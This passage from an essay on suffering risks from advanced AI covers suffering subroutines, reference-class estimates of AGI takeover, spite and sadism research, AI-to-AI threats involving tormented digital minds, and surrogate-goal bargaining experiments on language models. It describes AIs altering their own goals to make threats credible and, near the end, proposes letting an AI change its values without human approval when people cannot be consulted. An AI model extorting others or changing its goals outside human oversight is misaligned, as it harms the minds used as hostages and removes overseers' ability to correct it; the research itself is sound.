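The third item on Arbital's list is close to what Brian Tomasik calls "suffering subroutines". In programming, a subroutine is a set of instructions that does one task within a larger program. *What Are Suffering Subroutines?*, published by Reducing Suffering, extends the idea to any smaller agent that is part of a larger system and might suffer to some degree. The larger system's welfare may be no guide to the welfare of its parts. In the essay's example, the people of China simulate a brain by telephone. The simulated brain could be happy and relaxed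 while the people making the calls were exhausted.

A civilisation of happy digital people might therefore contain a great deal of hidden suffering. Tomasik suggests that it could contain more suffering than galaxies full of paperclip factories, because complex, human-like minds may have more sophisticated parts. For someone who cares about simple subroutines, the total amount of computation might matter more than how kindly a civilisation treats its citizens. Tomasik is undecided about whether to care about subroutines that much.

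Sotala and Gloor explain why an AI might give its workers something like pain. Pain steers animals away from harm, and because something like it exists in a wide variety of species, they think it may be the simplest way to do this. An AI building robots or software agents might use it too, if it were the most efficient way to get the behaviour it wanted.

Such workers might have few pleasures to compensate. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as running from danger, while positive ones encourage play and exploration that build skills and relationships. A worker that did one job and received everything it needed from the AI might have little use for positive emotions.

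It is also unclear whether happy workers would be the most productive. Bostrom writes that anxious or unhappy digital minds might do more work. The economist Robin Hanson expects software copies of human brains to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that the copies would be happy only if competition happened to reward happiness.

Under the relief test, suffering would be a means if an AI used pain to train its workers, and a by-product if the pain did nothing useful. It would not be an end in itself in either case.

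An AI could cause this kind of harm without being misaligned. Sotala and Gloor point out that one programmed to care only about humans might ignore the suffering of its own subroutines. Another, trying to create as much happiness as possible, might use suffering workers to settle space faster. They cite Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay loses 10^14 potential lives, which would give such an AI a strong reason not to wait for a kinder design.

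One published estimate is that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a trillion of them suffered severely, there would be 10 trillion victims, more than a thousand times the present human population.

### Reasons to doubt that digital workers would suffer

All of this depends on whether computer processes can feel. Some philosophers think that a process is conscious only if a mind can reflect on it or report it, which would exclude most subroutines. Sotala and Gloor call the question unresolved and note that suffering may require a specific kind of self-model (a system's representation of itself). They take this possibility from Metzinger's *Suffering* (2016), which describes its working concept of suffering as "rudimentary". An indifferent AI would be less likely to create suffering minds by accident if the requirement is strict, but it could create vast numbers of them without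 noticing if very simple algorithms can suffer.

Tomasik takes the second possibility seriously and has argued in a paper on reinforcement learning that some present-day AI agents "may indeed be marginally sentient". But goals and feelings are different, and a chess program's failure to achieve its goal when it loses doesn't by itself show that it feels bad about losing.

It can also be unclear what a simple process wants. Suppose parts of a neural network each vote for an action, and the action with the highest score wins. Reducing Suffering points out that a losing part could be trying to get its action chosen, or only reporting how good the action looks. Losing would frustrate a preference only in the first case, but the vote looks the same in both.

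A second objection is that an AI could design workers that don't suffer. The philosopher David Pearce proposes minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", which would always feel good but feel better when things went well. Machine learning offers some support for this. Suppose a program scores 0 for a correct action and −1 for a mistake. Raising both scores by 10, to 10 and 9, doesn't change the best strategy as long as the program can't change how many actions it takes. So a program can learn from mistakes without negative scores, although nobody knows whether a conscious program would feel better with the higher ones.

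Evolution's reliance on pain is weak evidence about what an engineer would choose, because evolution modifies existing animals step by step, while an AI could design workers from scratch. The AI might also find that consciousness of any kind wastes computing power, and build workers that feel nothing.

An AI with a small concern for digital minds might choose a painless design if that design needed only slightly more resources, much as a farmer might give hens roomier cages if they cost little more. But the AI would first have to recognise the digital minds as minds.

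### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

People hunted animals and later farmed them because they needed food. AI needs chips and electricity, which people's bodies can't supply, so it is much less likely to farm people than people's treatment of animals suggests.

People evolved to care about one another because they depended on cooperation, and some of that concern extends to animals. It has helped to free chimpanzees from laboratories and some hens from cages. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence with no rivals might have no comparable reason to develop empathy. Without empathy, it might treat a being it had a use for worse than people treat hens.

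An AI would also have far more control over the design of its victims. Breeders took decades to reshape the broiler, and they were still limited by the biology of a chicken. Someone designing a digital worker could choose what it feels, if anything, and so could remove suffering from production or make it much worse.

The comparison also rests on a single case. People slaughter billions of animals each year, but these deaths all result from the choices of one species, so they are not independent evidence about how powerful agents behave. Humans are apes that like meat, and nobody can tell from this case how much of their behaviour comes from intelligence.

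### More than one comparison

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tries to improve on the single analogy by using reference classes, which are groups of past events that a new event might belong to. How often an outcome occurred in each group gives a starting estimate of how likely it is to follow the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that exceeds human abilities. The reference classes include newly intelligent species, known threats to human survival, governments and companies, earlier inventions, existing AI systems and defective products.

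The species class is closest to the popular argument. About half of all large animal species died out shortly after humans reached their part of the world. But other apes are intelligent too, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions they have caused, so including them gives much lower figures.

| Comparison | Average share of large-animal species lost |
|---|---|
| Humans alone | 50% |
| The eight living species of great ape, including humans | 6.25% |
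| About 450 primate species, including humans | 0.11% |

The estimate therefore depends mainly on whether AGI resembles humans in particular or clever primates in general. Freitas-Groff also looks at mammals introduced to islands, which bring new abilities to a place much as AGI might. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by roughly 0.6 percentage points.

Across all the classes, the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4% depending on the method. The share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control ranges from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. In these estimates, AGI is much more likely to take a large share of resources than to kill everyone.

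Freitas-Groff warns that the exercise is rough and non-academic and involves many subjective choices. For example, the known threats to survival include asteroids, which don't pursue goals, so Freitas-Groff thinks estimates based on those threats are probably too low for AGI. Some of the data on AI are also old. One input is the share of work tasks from 2017 that technology could automate, and AI has improved greatly since.

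The study doesn't estimate how AGI would treat the people under its control, including whether it would exploit them. The same method could produce an estimate for exploitation, but the result would depend on whether we counted species or individuals. People have domesticated only a few dozen of the more than 6,000 species of mammals, so a powerful agent seems unlikely to keep any particular species for its own use. But a species that it does keep can become extremely numerous, as chickens have.

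## Cruelty, or suffering wanted for its own sake

A more efficient substitute can free a victim whom an agent uses for some other end, but not the victim of a cruel agent, which wants the suffering itself. The psychologist Roy Baumeister (2020), in *Human Evil*, describes the same difference from the victim's side. A robber who wants money will usually stop once he has it, but a victim has very little to offer a sadist.

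### Four motives that people call cruel

Psychologists usually define sadism as taking pleasure in another's pain. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk define three related motives. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines spite as a terminal preference for frustrating what others want. *Measurement Research Agenda* (Taylor) defines vengefulness as spite towards those an agent believes have wronged it, and punitiveness as a tendency to punish wrongdoers disproportionately harshly.

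Suppose a man pays for a tall fence just to block his neighbour's view of the sea. If he would do this to any neighbour, he is spiteful. If he does it because this neighbour reported him to the tax office, he is vengeful. If he enjoys watching the neighbour cry over it, he is sadistic. A magistrate who then jails the neighbour for ten years for kicking the fence is punitive, whatever the magistrate's motive.

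| Motive | If the victim vanished | If the suffering stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Sadism | The agent loses its pleasure | The agent loses its pleasure |
| Spite | The agent may lose a target, or may be satisfied if the victim wanted to live | The agent loses nothing while the victim's wishes stay frustrated |
| Vengefulness | The agent loses its revenge, unless it wanted the victim dead | The agent usually loses something, until it thinks the victim has paid |
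| Punitiveness | Depends on why the agent punishes | Depends on why the agent punishes |

Pure spite therefore isn't cruelty in the narrow sense. A purely spiteful man would be content with his fence even if his neighbour took a pill that stopped him minding the loss of the view, as long as the neighbour still wanted it. Human spite is rarely this pure, since most people who block a view out of spite hope to upset someone. But the difference could matter a great deal in an AI, because most beings want to live. A spiteful AI could frustrate that desire by killing them, while a sadistic one would need them alive.

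Vengefulness often has a limit, because the avenger eventually feels that the victim has suffered enough. But Macé and colleagues point out that several belief systems have included eternal torment as a punishment for sinners.

### Why deterrence is a hard case

A judge who fines speeding drivers to make others slow down needs the fine to hurt, because a painless fine wouldn't deter anyone. The driver's suffering is a means, like the suffering the interrogator causes in the opening section. If the roads would be just as safe without the fine, the judge would have no reason to impose it, but someone who wants the driver to suffer for what he did still would.

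In practice the two are hard to tell apart. Punishment comes too late to prevent the offence, so anyone who relies on deterrence must be willing to inflict harm that does no good in the case at hand. Wanting to inflict that harm may be the simplest way to be reliably willing. Macé and colleagues say deterrence probably explains why people evolved to be vengeful. But they cite a review which found that people don't seem to think about deterrence when they take revenge, and sometimes take it in ways that wouldn't deter anyone.

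Secrecy helps to separate vengeance from deterrence as motives for punishment. Suppose an offender can never offend again and nobody will ever hear of the punishment. A judge interested only in deterrence has no reason to punish, but a vengeful one does.

AI developers can't avoid the problem by training systems never to punish, because a system that never retaliates is easy to exploit. Training may also fail to limit how harsh the punishment is. For example, a group of AI systems might cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If none of them betrays another during training, the punishment never happens, so training doesn't correct its severity.

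### Experiments on everyday sadism

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, gave 71 psychology students a choice of four unpleasant tasks: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring pain from ice water. The bugs were three live woodlice in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. Students who chose to kill them had to drop them into a modified coffee grinder, force down the lid and grind. The machine made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the woodlice away from the blades.

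About 27% of the students chose to kill, 27% to help, 34% to clean toilets and 13% to endure the ice water. Those who had scored higher on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to choose killing. Students who scored one standard deviation higher had roughly double the odds of choosing it, after adjusting for gender, fear of bugs and three related traits, which were psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). Among high scorers, those who killed reported more pleasure afterwards than those who chose other tasks. Among low scorers, reported pleasure did not differ between the two groups.

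The link between sadism and the choice of task is fragile. Without the adjustments for gender and fear of bugs, chance alone would produce a link at least as strong about one time in ten. The "sadists" were also only students who scored well above their classmates' average for sadism. And the experiment can't show that they wanted the woodlice to suffer. They may have enjoyed the crunch or the power, and many people doubt that woodlice feel anything.

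A second experiment came closer to testing for cruelty. Another 71 students played a reaction game against a supposed opponent, and the winner of each round could blast the loser with unpleasant noise. The opponent always chose not to. When blasting took no extra work, students who scored high on sadism or psychopathy gave stronger blasts. Other students had to earn each blast by counting letters in pages of nonsense text, and among them only sadism predicted who would do the work.

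Someone who accepts boredom to hurt a harmless stranger behaves as if c, the weight on the victim's welfare, is negative. But this result was also not statistically significant by the usual standard once the related traits were taken into account, and the reported statistics imply that the analysis covered only 27 of the 39 students in that group.

### What people admit to

Surveys reach many more people. *What is malevolence?*, a post on dark personality traits, reports answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries and results from a German household survey. Trinity College Dublin's *From psychopaths to ‘everyday sadists’* gives a figure for students.

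| What people said about themselves | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They would take a punch if someone they disliked got two | 37,000 people | 21% |
| They would like to make some people suffer, even if they went to hell too | 37,000 people | 17% |
| Hurting people would not make them very uncomfortable | 37,000 people | 12% |
| They take revenge for a serious wrong | German households, 2021 | About 12% |
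| They get pleasure from hurting others | Undergraduates | About 6% |

The 17% figure is less alarming than it looks because the question was about "some people". Someone thinking of the man who murdered their sister could agree without wanting to hurt anyone else, so the answer mixes vengefulness with sadism. The first question has a similar problem because it measures spite towards someone the respondent already dislikes. The 6% who admit to pleasure are probably the closest match to sadism, though even they may be thinking of teasing a friend.

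*What is malevolence?* acknowledges that perhaps 4% of respondents answered insincerely about wanting others to suffer, but argues that more people have reason to hide such wishes than to invent them. The most dangerous people may also be the best at hiding them.

The review article *Sadism* criticizes most sadism questionnaires for including ambiguous items. One item asks whether people sometimes get so angry that they want to hurt someone, which is a better measure of temper. Another asks whether they know how to hurt someone with words alone, which nearly everyone does. Researchers also disagree about whether sadism includes hurting people for power. By the relief test, a bully who wants only obedience is using suffering as a means, because he would be satisfied if the victim obeyed without suffering.

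Most people who commit violence don't seem to enjoy it. *The Psychology of Evil, Part 1* (2017), a blog post on Baumeister's work, says that about 5% of them become sadists and that guilt restrains the rest. *Unmasking Malevolence*, a review of Baumeister's book *Evil*, quotes the book's conclusion that sadistic pleasure is genuine, unusual and behind only a minority of evil. Victims often remember their attackers laughing, but Baumeister cites research suggesting that attackers usually laugh to cope with distress.

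The 5% figure is only a rough guide, because perpetrators have good reason to deny enjoying it and victims tend to assume that they did. In one experiment Baumeister describes, people read about an incident and then retold it as if they had been the victim or the perpetrator. Both groups distorted the facts by about the same amount.

### How much harm to animals is deliberate

Temple Grandin, an American animal scientist who designs equipment for handling livestock, surveyed slaughter plants in the 1980s and reported in 1988 that deliberate cruelty happened regularly in 32% of them. The share of animals that workers abused must have been much lower, since one cruel worker could be enough for a plant to count. The 32% could also be too low, because workers may have behaved better while she was watching. Grandin found that abuse depended heavily on whether managers tolerated it. Industry audits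 based on her scoring system now automatically fail a plant if the auditor sees a deliberate act of abuse.

In blood sports, people gather to watch animals being hurt. The Roman emperor Trajan reportedly had 11,000 animals killed in one series of games. English crowds watched dogs attack tethered bulls and bears until Parliament banned baiting in 1835. Cockfighting was legal in part of the United States until 2008 and is still popular in the Philippines.

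Even in blood sports, the motives were mixed. Gamblers at a cockfight needed a winner more than they needed the loser to suffer. Some English towns required butchers to have bulls baited before slaughter because people thought it made the meat tender, so the suffering was a means to an end. Some spectators came for the danger or the company. But a crowd that would have been disappointed if a baited bear had felt no pain was cruel in the narrow sense.

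Nobody counts the animals that people hurt for the sake of hurting them, so any total is a guess. A deliberately high guess is that blood sports kill 100 million animals a year and that workers torment 1% of the land animals people slaughter, or about 880 million. Together, these equal just over 1% of the number slaughtered.

The share of suffering would be far smaller, because most abuse is brief. A hundred broilers that live for six weeks spend a total of about six million minutes on the farm. If a worker torments one of them for ten minutes, each of those minutes would have to be about 600,000 times as bad as an ordinary minute of a broiler's life for the torment to cause as much suffering as all the other minutes combined. Torment can be much worse than lameness or hunger, but it is hard to believe that it is that much worse.

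The estimate leaves out recreational fishing, which would be far larger than everything it includes. Steven Cooke and Ian Cowx estimated in 2004 that anglers catch about 47 billion fish a year. Anglers want a fish that fights, but most would lose nothing if it fought just as hard without feeling anything, so by the relief test they are using the fish for sport.

### Whether routine use makes people cruel

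One objection to this accounting is that farming and slaughter may produce the cruelty that goes with them, and there is some evidence for this. In a 2009 study, Amy Fitzgerald and colleagues found more arrests for violent crime in American counties where more people worked in slaughterhouses, a pattern they didn't find for similar industries. The study couldn't show that slaughterhouse workers committed the crimes, but its results are consistent with the work brutalising people.

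Baumeister proposes that hurting someone is usually distressing at first, and that the body counteracts the distress with a feeling of relief. With repetition the distress fades and the relief grows, until a few people seek it out, much as skydivers learn to enjoy a fall that once terrified them. If he is right, organized killing on a large scale will produce some sadists who would otherwise never have learned to enjoy cruelty.

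Routine killing will probably produce many more workers who feel nothing than workers who are cruel. Grandin thought that most workers who did the killing did it mechanically. In the formula for K, routine pushes a worker's c towards zero much more often than below zero. Cruel workers can make an animal's last minutes much worse, but they have no more say than kind ones in how the company keeps its animals.

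Baumeister's mechanism also depends on human body chemistry. An AI that used workers who suffered would not become cruel through this mechanism, although its training might make it cruel in other ways.

### When selection favours spite

According to Macé and colleagues, few people have a general wish to seriously harm others. We would expect this if harming others usually wastes effort that an agent could spend on itself. But harming others can benefit an agent whose success depends on its standing relative to them.

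Two players each start with 50 points. Each can either work, which adds 5 points to their own score, or sabotage, which lowers their own score by 2 points and the other player's by 8. The table shows the final scores, with player A's first.

| | B works | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **A works** | 55, 55 | 47, 48 |
| **A sabotages** | 48, 47 | 40, 40 |

If each player's reward is their own score, A should always work, because working earns A 7 more points than sabotage whatever B does. Now suppose the reward is the player's lead over the other. If B works, A gets a lead of 0 by working and 1 by sabotaging. If B sabotages, A is 1 point behind after working and level after sabotaging. Sabotage is always better under this reward, so both players sabotage and finish with 40 points each. If both had worked, they would also have finished level, but with 55 each.

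More generally, suppose a player's reward is their own score minus λ times the rival's, where λ measures how much relative standing counts. An act that lowers the player's score by k and the rival's by h changes the reward by λh − k, so it beats doing nothing whenever λh is greater than k. This never happens when λ is 0, but when λ is 1, which makes the game zero-sum, it happens whenever the act lowers the rival's score more than the player's.

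Extra players weaken the incentive to sabotage. If A's reward depends on A's lead over the average of two rivals, taking 8 points from one of them increases that lead by only 4. A gives up 2 points to do this, so sabotage gains A 2 points, compared with 5 from working. However, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld notes in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* that if only two entrants in a large tournament have a real chance of first place and can recognise each other, they face the same incentive as in a two-player game.

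Several kinds of AI training resemble this. In self-play at games such as Go or poker, one copy's gain is the other's loss. Some developers train a population of agents in a shared environment and keep those that rank highest, which rewards an agent for lowering the others' scores. Contests that pay only the top entries give the people who design the agents the same incentive.

Other training uses relative scores without rewarding sabotage. For example, some methods for training language models compare several answers to the same question and reinforce the better ones. As long as the model produces each answer separately, one answer can't make another worse, so the training doesn't reward spite. That could change if the competing agents shared a workspace.

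Macé and colleagues describe three other ways training might select for spite. A reputation for spite can be useful, because others give way to an agent that seems willing to suffer losses in a fight. An AI that imitates people may copy their habit of retaliating even when it does them no good. Or an AI may learn a reasonable response to competition and apply it in situations where it isn't appropriate.

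None of this shows that training would produce an AI that wants suffering. An agent rewarded for beating its rivals might harm them only when that helps it win, and lose interest when the contest ends. Even if it came to want its rivals to fail for its own satisfaction, it would want them to score low in a game, not to be in pain. To become cruel, it would have to generalise from wanting to lower scores to wanting to frustrate other minds, and then to wanting them to suffer.

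The incentive is at least easy to remove. Oesterheld suggests splitting the entrants into two groups, having each entrant play only against members of the other group, and ranking entrants only within their own group. Nobody then competes for rank with an opponent they could harm. However, each entrant faces about half as many opponents, so the scores are less reliable.

### Malevolent rulers

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that sadists do far more damage when they rule than when they have no power and can hurt only a few people. They use "malevolent" for anyone with strongly sadistic, psychopathic, narcissistic or Machiavellian traits, and their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. Mao took pleasure in watching torture. According to his minister Albert Speer, Hitler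 loved a film of the slow hanging of the men who had plotted to kill him, and had it shown repeatedly. All three had police and armies to hurt people for them, and few of those who obeyed needed to want the suffering themselves.

Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in rulers who caused disasters, and political instability or extreme ideology may explain more than personality does. Baumeister blames idealism for the worst death tolls of the twentieth century. In reply, Althaus and Baumann point to leaders such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, who held power in fairly autocratic systems and used it much less destructively.

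Tens of millions of people starved in Mao's Great Leap Forward, largely because the state took their grain for the cities and for export. The government wanted the grain, and would have lost nothing if the peasants had somehow stayed healthy without it. By the two tests, most of those deaths therefore came from use without concern, even though Mao also enjoyed cruelty. Althaus and Baumann's argument still applies, since their idea of malevolence includes callousness, but it is weaker evidence about what a ruler who mainly wanted suffering would do.

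People with such traits may not be rare among the powerful. *What is malevolence?* cites an analysis of 16 samples which found psychopathy in about 4.5% of adults and 12.9% of people in certain professional groups, including managers and executives. But the central feature of psychopathy is a lack of empathy, so we can't tell from these figures how many people in power want others to suffer.

Past tyrants also faced limits. They grew old and died, and they depended on helpers who could desert or overthrow them. Althaus and Baumann worry that a ruler with an obedient superintelligence and a copy of his own mind running on a computer might escape both limits.

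## Threats, or suffering used as leverage

An agent with no taste for cruelty may still torment others on purpose to put pressure on someone who cares about them. A threat is a commitment to cause harm unless another party gives way. The agent wants only the concession, so the suffering is a means, as it is for the kidnapper in the opening section.

### When a threat pays

Suppose an AI system, B, controls a cluster of asteroids that it values at 10. Another system, A, also values them at 10. B cares about a population of digital minds, and A does not. A threatens to run copies of those minds in agony unless B hands over the asteroids. Carrying out the threat would use computing power that A values at 2, and B would count the agony as a loss of 40.

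| What happens | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| B gives way | +10 | −10 |
| B refuses and A backs down | 0 | 0 |
| B refuses and A carries out the threat | −2 | −40 |

Once B has refused, tormenting the minds would only lower A's payoff by 2, so A would do better to back down. If B foresees this, it will refuse despite the threat. A therefore has to commit itself to the threat before B decides, for instance by handing the job to a program that nobody can stop, or by building a reputation for always carrying out its threats.

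B loses 10 by giving way. If B thinks A will carry out the threat with probability q, B loses 40q on average by refusing, so it should give way when q is above 25%. This threshold depends on how much B cares about the agony. If B counted it as a loss of only 8, B would refuse even a threat it was sure A would carry out, and if B didn't care at all, A would have no reason to harm the minds.

If targets give way to a binding threat with probability p, A gains 10p and loses 2(1 − p) on average, so the threat is worth making when p is above one in six. If one target in five gives way, A gains 10 and loses 8 from five threats, so it profits even though it carries out four of them. The less A loses by causing suffering, the more often targets can refuse before its threats stop being profitable.

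B might refuse because it thinks A is bluffing, because it cares less than A assumed, or on principle. A reputation for always refusing would protect B, since A would gain nothing by threatening it, but only if A knew of that reputation before committing to the threat. Whatever B's reason, if A has committed to carrying out the threat, the minds suffer and both systems end up worse off than if A had never made it.

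Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an advanced AI could have an instrumental reason to change its own goals, both to make its threats believable and to resist blackmail. In the example, A would have to value the minds' agony at more than 2 to gain overall from carrying out the threat. A would then want the suffering for its own sake, which is cruelty in the narrow sense, though it would have adopted that goal for purely strategic reasons.

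### Pets as hostages

In the closest case involving animals, abusers hurt or threaten pets to control a partner. The National Coalition Against Domestic Violence's *Pets & Domestic Violence* (2022) quotes a woman describing a man who would torture her cat and dog if he suspected she was leaving, "until he is convinced that I am not leaving him". He stopped once he had what he wanted, which a sadist might not have done. In *I Couldn’t Leave the Farm*, a study of rural women, a survivor recalled hearing that the dog would die if she didn't come back.

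The *National Survey on Domestic Violence and Pets* (Urban Resource Institute and National Domestic Violence Hotline, 2021) covered nearly 2,500 people who had contacted the hotline. The abuser had threatened to harm or kill a pet, according to 37% of them, and 29% said a pet had already been harmed. Half would not consider going to a shelter without their pets.

People who call a hotline are not typical, but studies with comparison groups also find a large difference. Barrett, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2017), in *Animal maltreatment as a risk marker of more frequent and severe forms*, describe two such studies. In one, 54% of abused women said their partner had hurt or killed a pet, compared with 5% of women who had not experienced abuse. In the other, the figures were 53% and 0%.

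Abusers also seem to choose animals their partners love. *Animal-Inclusive Protection Order Statutes* (Fitzgerald, 2025) reports research in which abusers were more likely to mistreat the animals their victims were more attached to. The payoff example predicts this, since a pet the victim doesn't care about gives an abuser no leverage. But women who love their pets may also be more likely to notice and report abuse, which could explain part of the pattern.

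Threats against pets often keep victims with their abusers. *Barriers to Implementing On-Site Companion Animal Programs in U.S. Domestic Violence Shelters* describes a sample of 55 women in Canadian shelters, 56% of whom had delayed leaving because they feared for their pets. Women's Refuge (2019), a New Zealand organisation, found that believing an abuser will follow through is a compelling reason to stay. Threats are easier to believe when the abuser has already hurt an animal.

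Control doesn't explain all of the abuse. Fitzgerald, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Animal Maltreatment in the Context of Intimate Partner Violence*, found that survivors clearly saw threats, neglect and emotional abuse of their pets as attempts to upset and control them. The results for physical abuse were less clear, and some men who kick a dog may simply be angry. In a survey of 1,283 women in Texas shelters, cited by Barrett and colleagues, each measure of controlling behaviour accounted for only about 4% to 10% of the variation in animal abuse.

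Moving the pets out of the abuser's reach removes the leverage. By the time of Fitzgerald's study, 41 US states and Washington DC let courts include animals in protection orders. Of 702 shelters surveyed in Canada and the US, a quarter could house pets on site and 42% had arrangements to house them elsewhere. Digital minds might be much harder to protect in this way, because an AI could create new victims to threaten.

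### Conflict between AI systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a UK charity, treats conflict between advanced AI systems as a main source of s-risk. Taylor writes that its primary concern is AI systems deliberately creating suffering during such conflict. Taylor thinks traits such as spite and a tendency to make large threats or escalate disputes would make this more likely. Taylor also includes a willingness to gamble, since conflict makes an agent's final share of resources less predictable.

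Suffering could be used as leverage only if at least two powerful agents could damage each other's interests. If one AI quickly gained a decisive lead, as Soares expects, it could take what it wanted without threatening anyone. The target of the threat would also have to care about minds that can suffer. An AI that wanted only paperclips would be threatened with the loss of paperclips, not with suffering. The most exposed targets would be people who care about the welfare of others, and any AI that shared their values.

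Sceptics reply that sufficiently rational agents would settle, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls a conflict costly if everyone involved would have preferred another available outcome. Suppose A and B dispute resources worth 100. Each would lose 5 by fighting, and both know that A would win 60% of the time. If they fight, A can expect 55 and B can expect 35. Any split that gives A between 55 and 65 is at least as good for both, so they should agree on one.

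But the two systems may not know each other's strength. If A thinks it would win 70% of the time and B thinks A would win only 50%, A will hold out for at least 65 and B for at least 45. These demands add up to 110, so no split satisfies both. Each could try to prove its strength, but each also has a reason to exaggerate, and revealing a secret weapon may make it useless. An AI could let its rival inspect a copy of its code, but the rival would need a way to check that the copy was genuine.

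Bargains can also fail because nobody can guarantee them. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that this problem is especially likely between people and AI, because an AI's power may grow quickly and unevenly. An AI that expects to be much stronger next year can't easily convince people that it will still honour this year's agreement, so people may prefer to fight while they still have a chance.

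Being able to make binding commitments should help with broken promises, but it creates a different danger. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verifying each other's commitments takes time, both may lock in the demand before finding out that the total is 120%. Each could promise to back down if the demands clashed. But a rival that knew this could demand more and wait for it to back down, so each may make its demand unconditional.

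Some agents, such as spiteful ones, may not see conflict as a loss. Greater intelligence should help other agents judge a rival's strength, but it wouldn't undo a commitment that had already taken effect. Nobody knows how often capable systems would fail to settle, because none has yet bargained over stakes like these. The Center bases its case on incentives and the record of human conflict.

### Surrogate goals

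A surrogate goal makes an agent respond to threats against something harmless as if they were threats against something it cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in 2017.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a threat in a business dispute. Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he leaves the local market.

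1. Before any threat, Bob makes his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on the adverts.
2. Alice checks that the agent really has this goal.
3. She threatens to burn $100 instead. This would cost her no more than the adverts, and the agent is just as likely to give way.
4. If the agent refuses, Alice burns her money and Bob's business comes to no harm.

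If the agent cares equally about the surrogate goal and its original goals, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, so DiGiovanni describes agents that care slightly more about the surrogate. In the payoff example, B could adopt the goal of preventing A from wasting 2 units of computing power on meaningless sums. If B then refused A's demand and A carried out its threat, A would still lose 2, but B would lose nothing it originally cared about, and no mind would suffer.

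Surrogate goals don't stop extortion. A gains as much from threats as before, and B still loses the asteroids whenever it gives in. B must keep acting as if it could lose 40 by refusing, even though nobody would get hurt. If B started refusing more often because the new threat was harmless, A would have a reason to go back to threatening the minds.

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and tried to make language models give in to both equally often. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Further training on examples of the desired responses, called fine-tuning, worked best.

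A three-step method came close. The first prompt asked the model whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money. If so, a second prompt had the model rewrite that threat as the corresponding ordinary threat. A third prompt, which didn't mention surrogate goals, asked for a response to the rewritten version. The team also tried fine-tuning a model for the rewriting step.

An agent with a surrogate goal shouldn't start trying to save banknotes when nobody is making a threat. The team tested this with 1,216 further scenarios. The three-step method changed the models' likelihood of acting to save the money by about 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9. The three-step method therefore looked best overall.

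The experiments used models that are now long outdated, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The team also had to adjust the prompts before testing, because some models never gave in and others gave in even to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas. The models could only give in or refuse, and no real opponent chose the threats. The results therefore show that a model can treat two kinds of threat alike, but not that a threatener would trust it to do so and switch to the harmless kind.

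### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain without leaving any of them worse off than under their original strategies, whatever those were. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair, and they can keep making the same demands.

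For example, they could agree to simulate a war if talks fail, and to accept the result instead of fighting. This would reduce suffering only if the simulation contained no minds detailed enough to suffer.

DiGiovanni also describes "renegotiation", using two AI systems that are bargaining over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share of those values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get its way. Their demands are incompatible, so the device goes off. Renegotiation would change this in three steps:

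1. Each system keeps its original demand but adds a clause that applies only if the other has a similar clause.
2. If the demands clash, each proposes a fallback that both prefer to the doomsday device, such as trying to take over without using it.
3. If the proposals match, they follow the fallback. Otherwise they carry out their original plans.

The fallback here is still a fight for control of the world, but a less destructive one. Either system might still reject the arrangement, because its rival may demand more if failed talks would do less damage, just as insured drivers may take more risks. To prevent this, a system could join only if its rival makes the same demands it would have made had the system not joined. The two might also disagree about which fallback to use, and would then have to bargain over that too.

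DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, each agent would choose to renegotiate and would then do at least as well as in its worst efficient outcome. In the payoff example, B could then lose at most 10, as it would by giving way, rather than 40. The assumptions include that the agents choose their programs independently, can read each other's code, and believe that a rival who refuses to renegotiate won't punish them for being willing to.

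DiGiovanni is now trying to relax these assumptions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes its work on safe Pareto improvements as conceptual, and the idea remains largely theoretical apart from the experiments on surrogate goals. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, and plans to test whether the models make commitments that would rule such improvements out.

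DiGiovanni thinks any AI advanced enough to cause a catastrophic conflict would probably work out these methods for itself, but worries that earlier decisions could prevent it from using them. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal, even to protect other minds from torment. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult people.

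## Goals that nearly match human values

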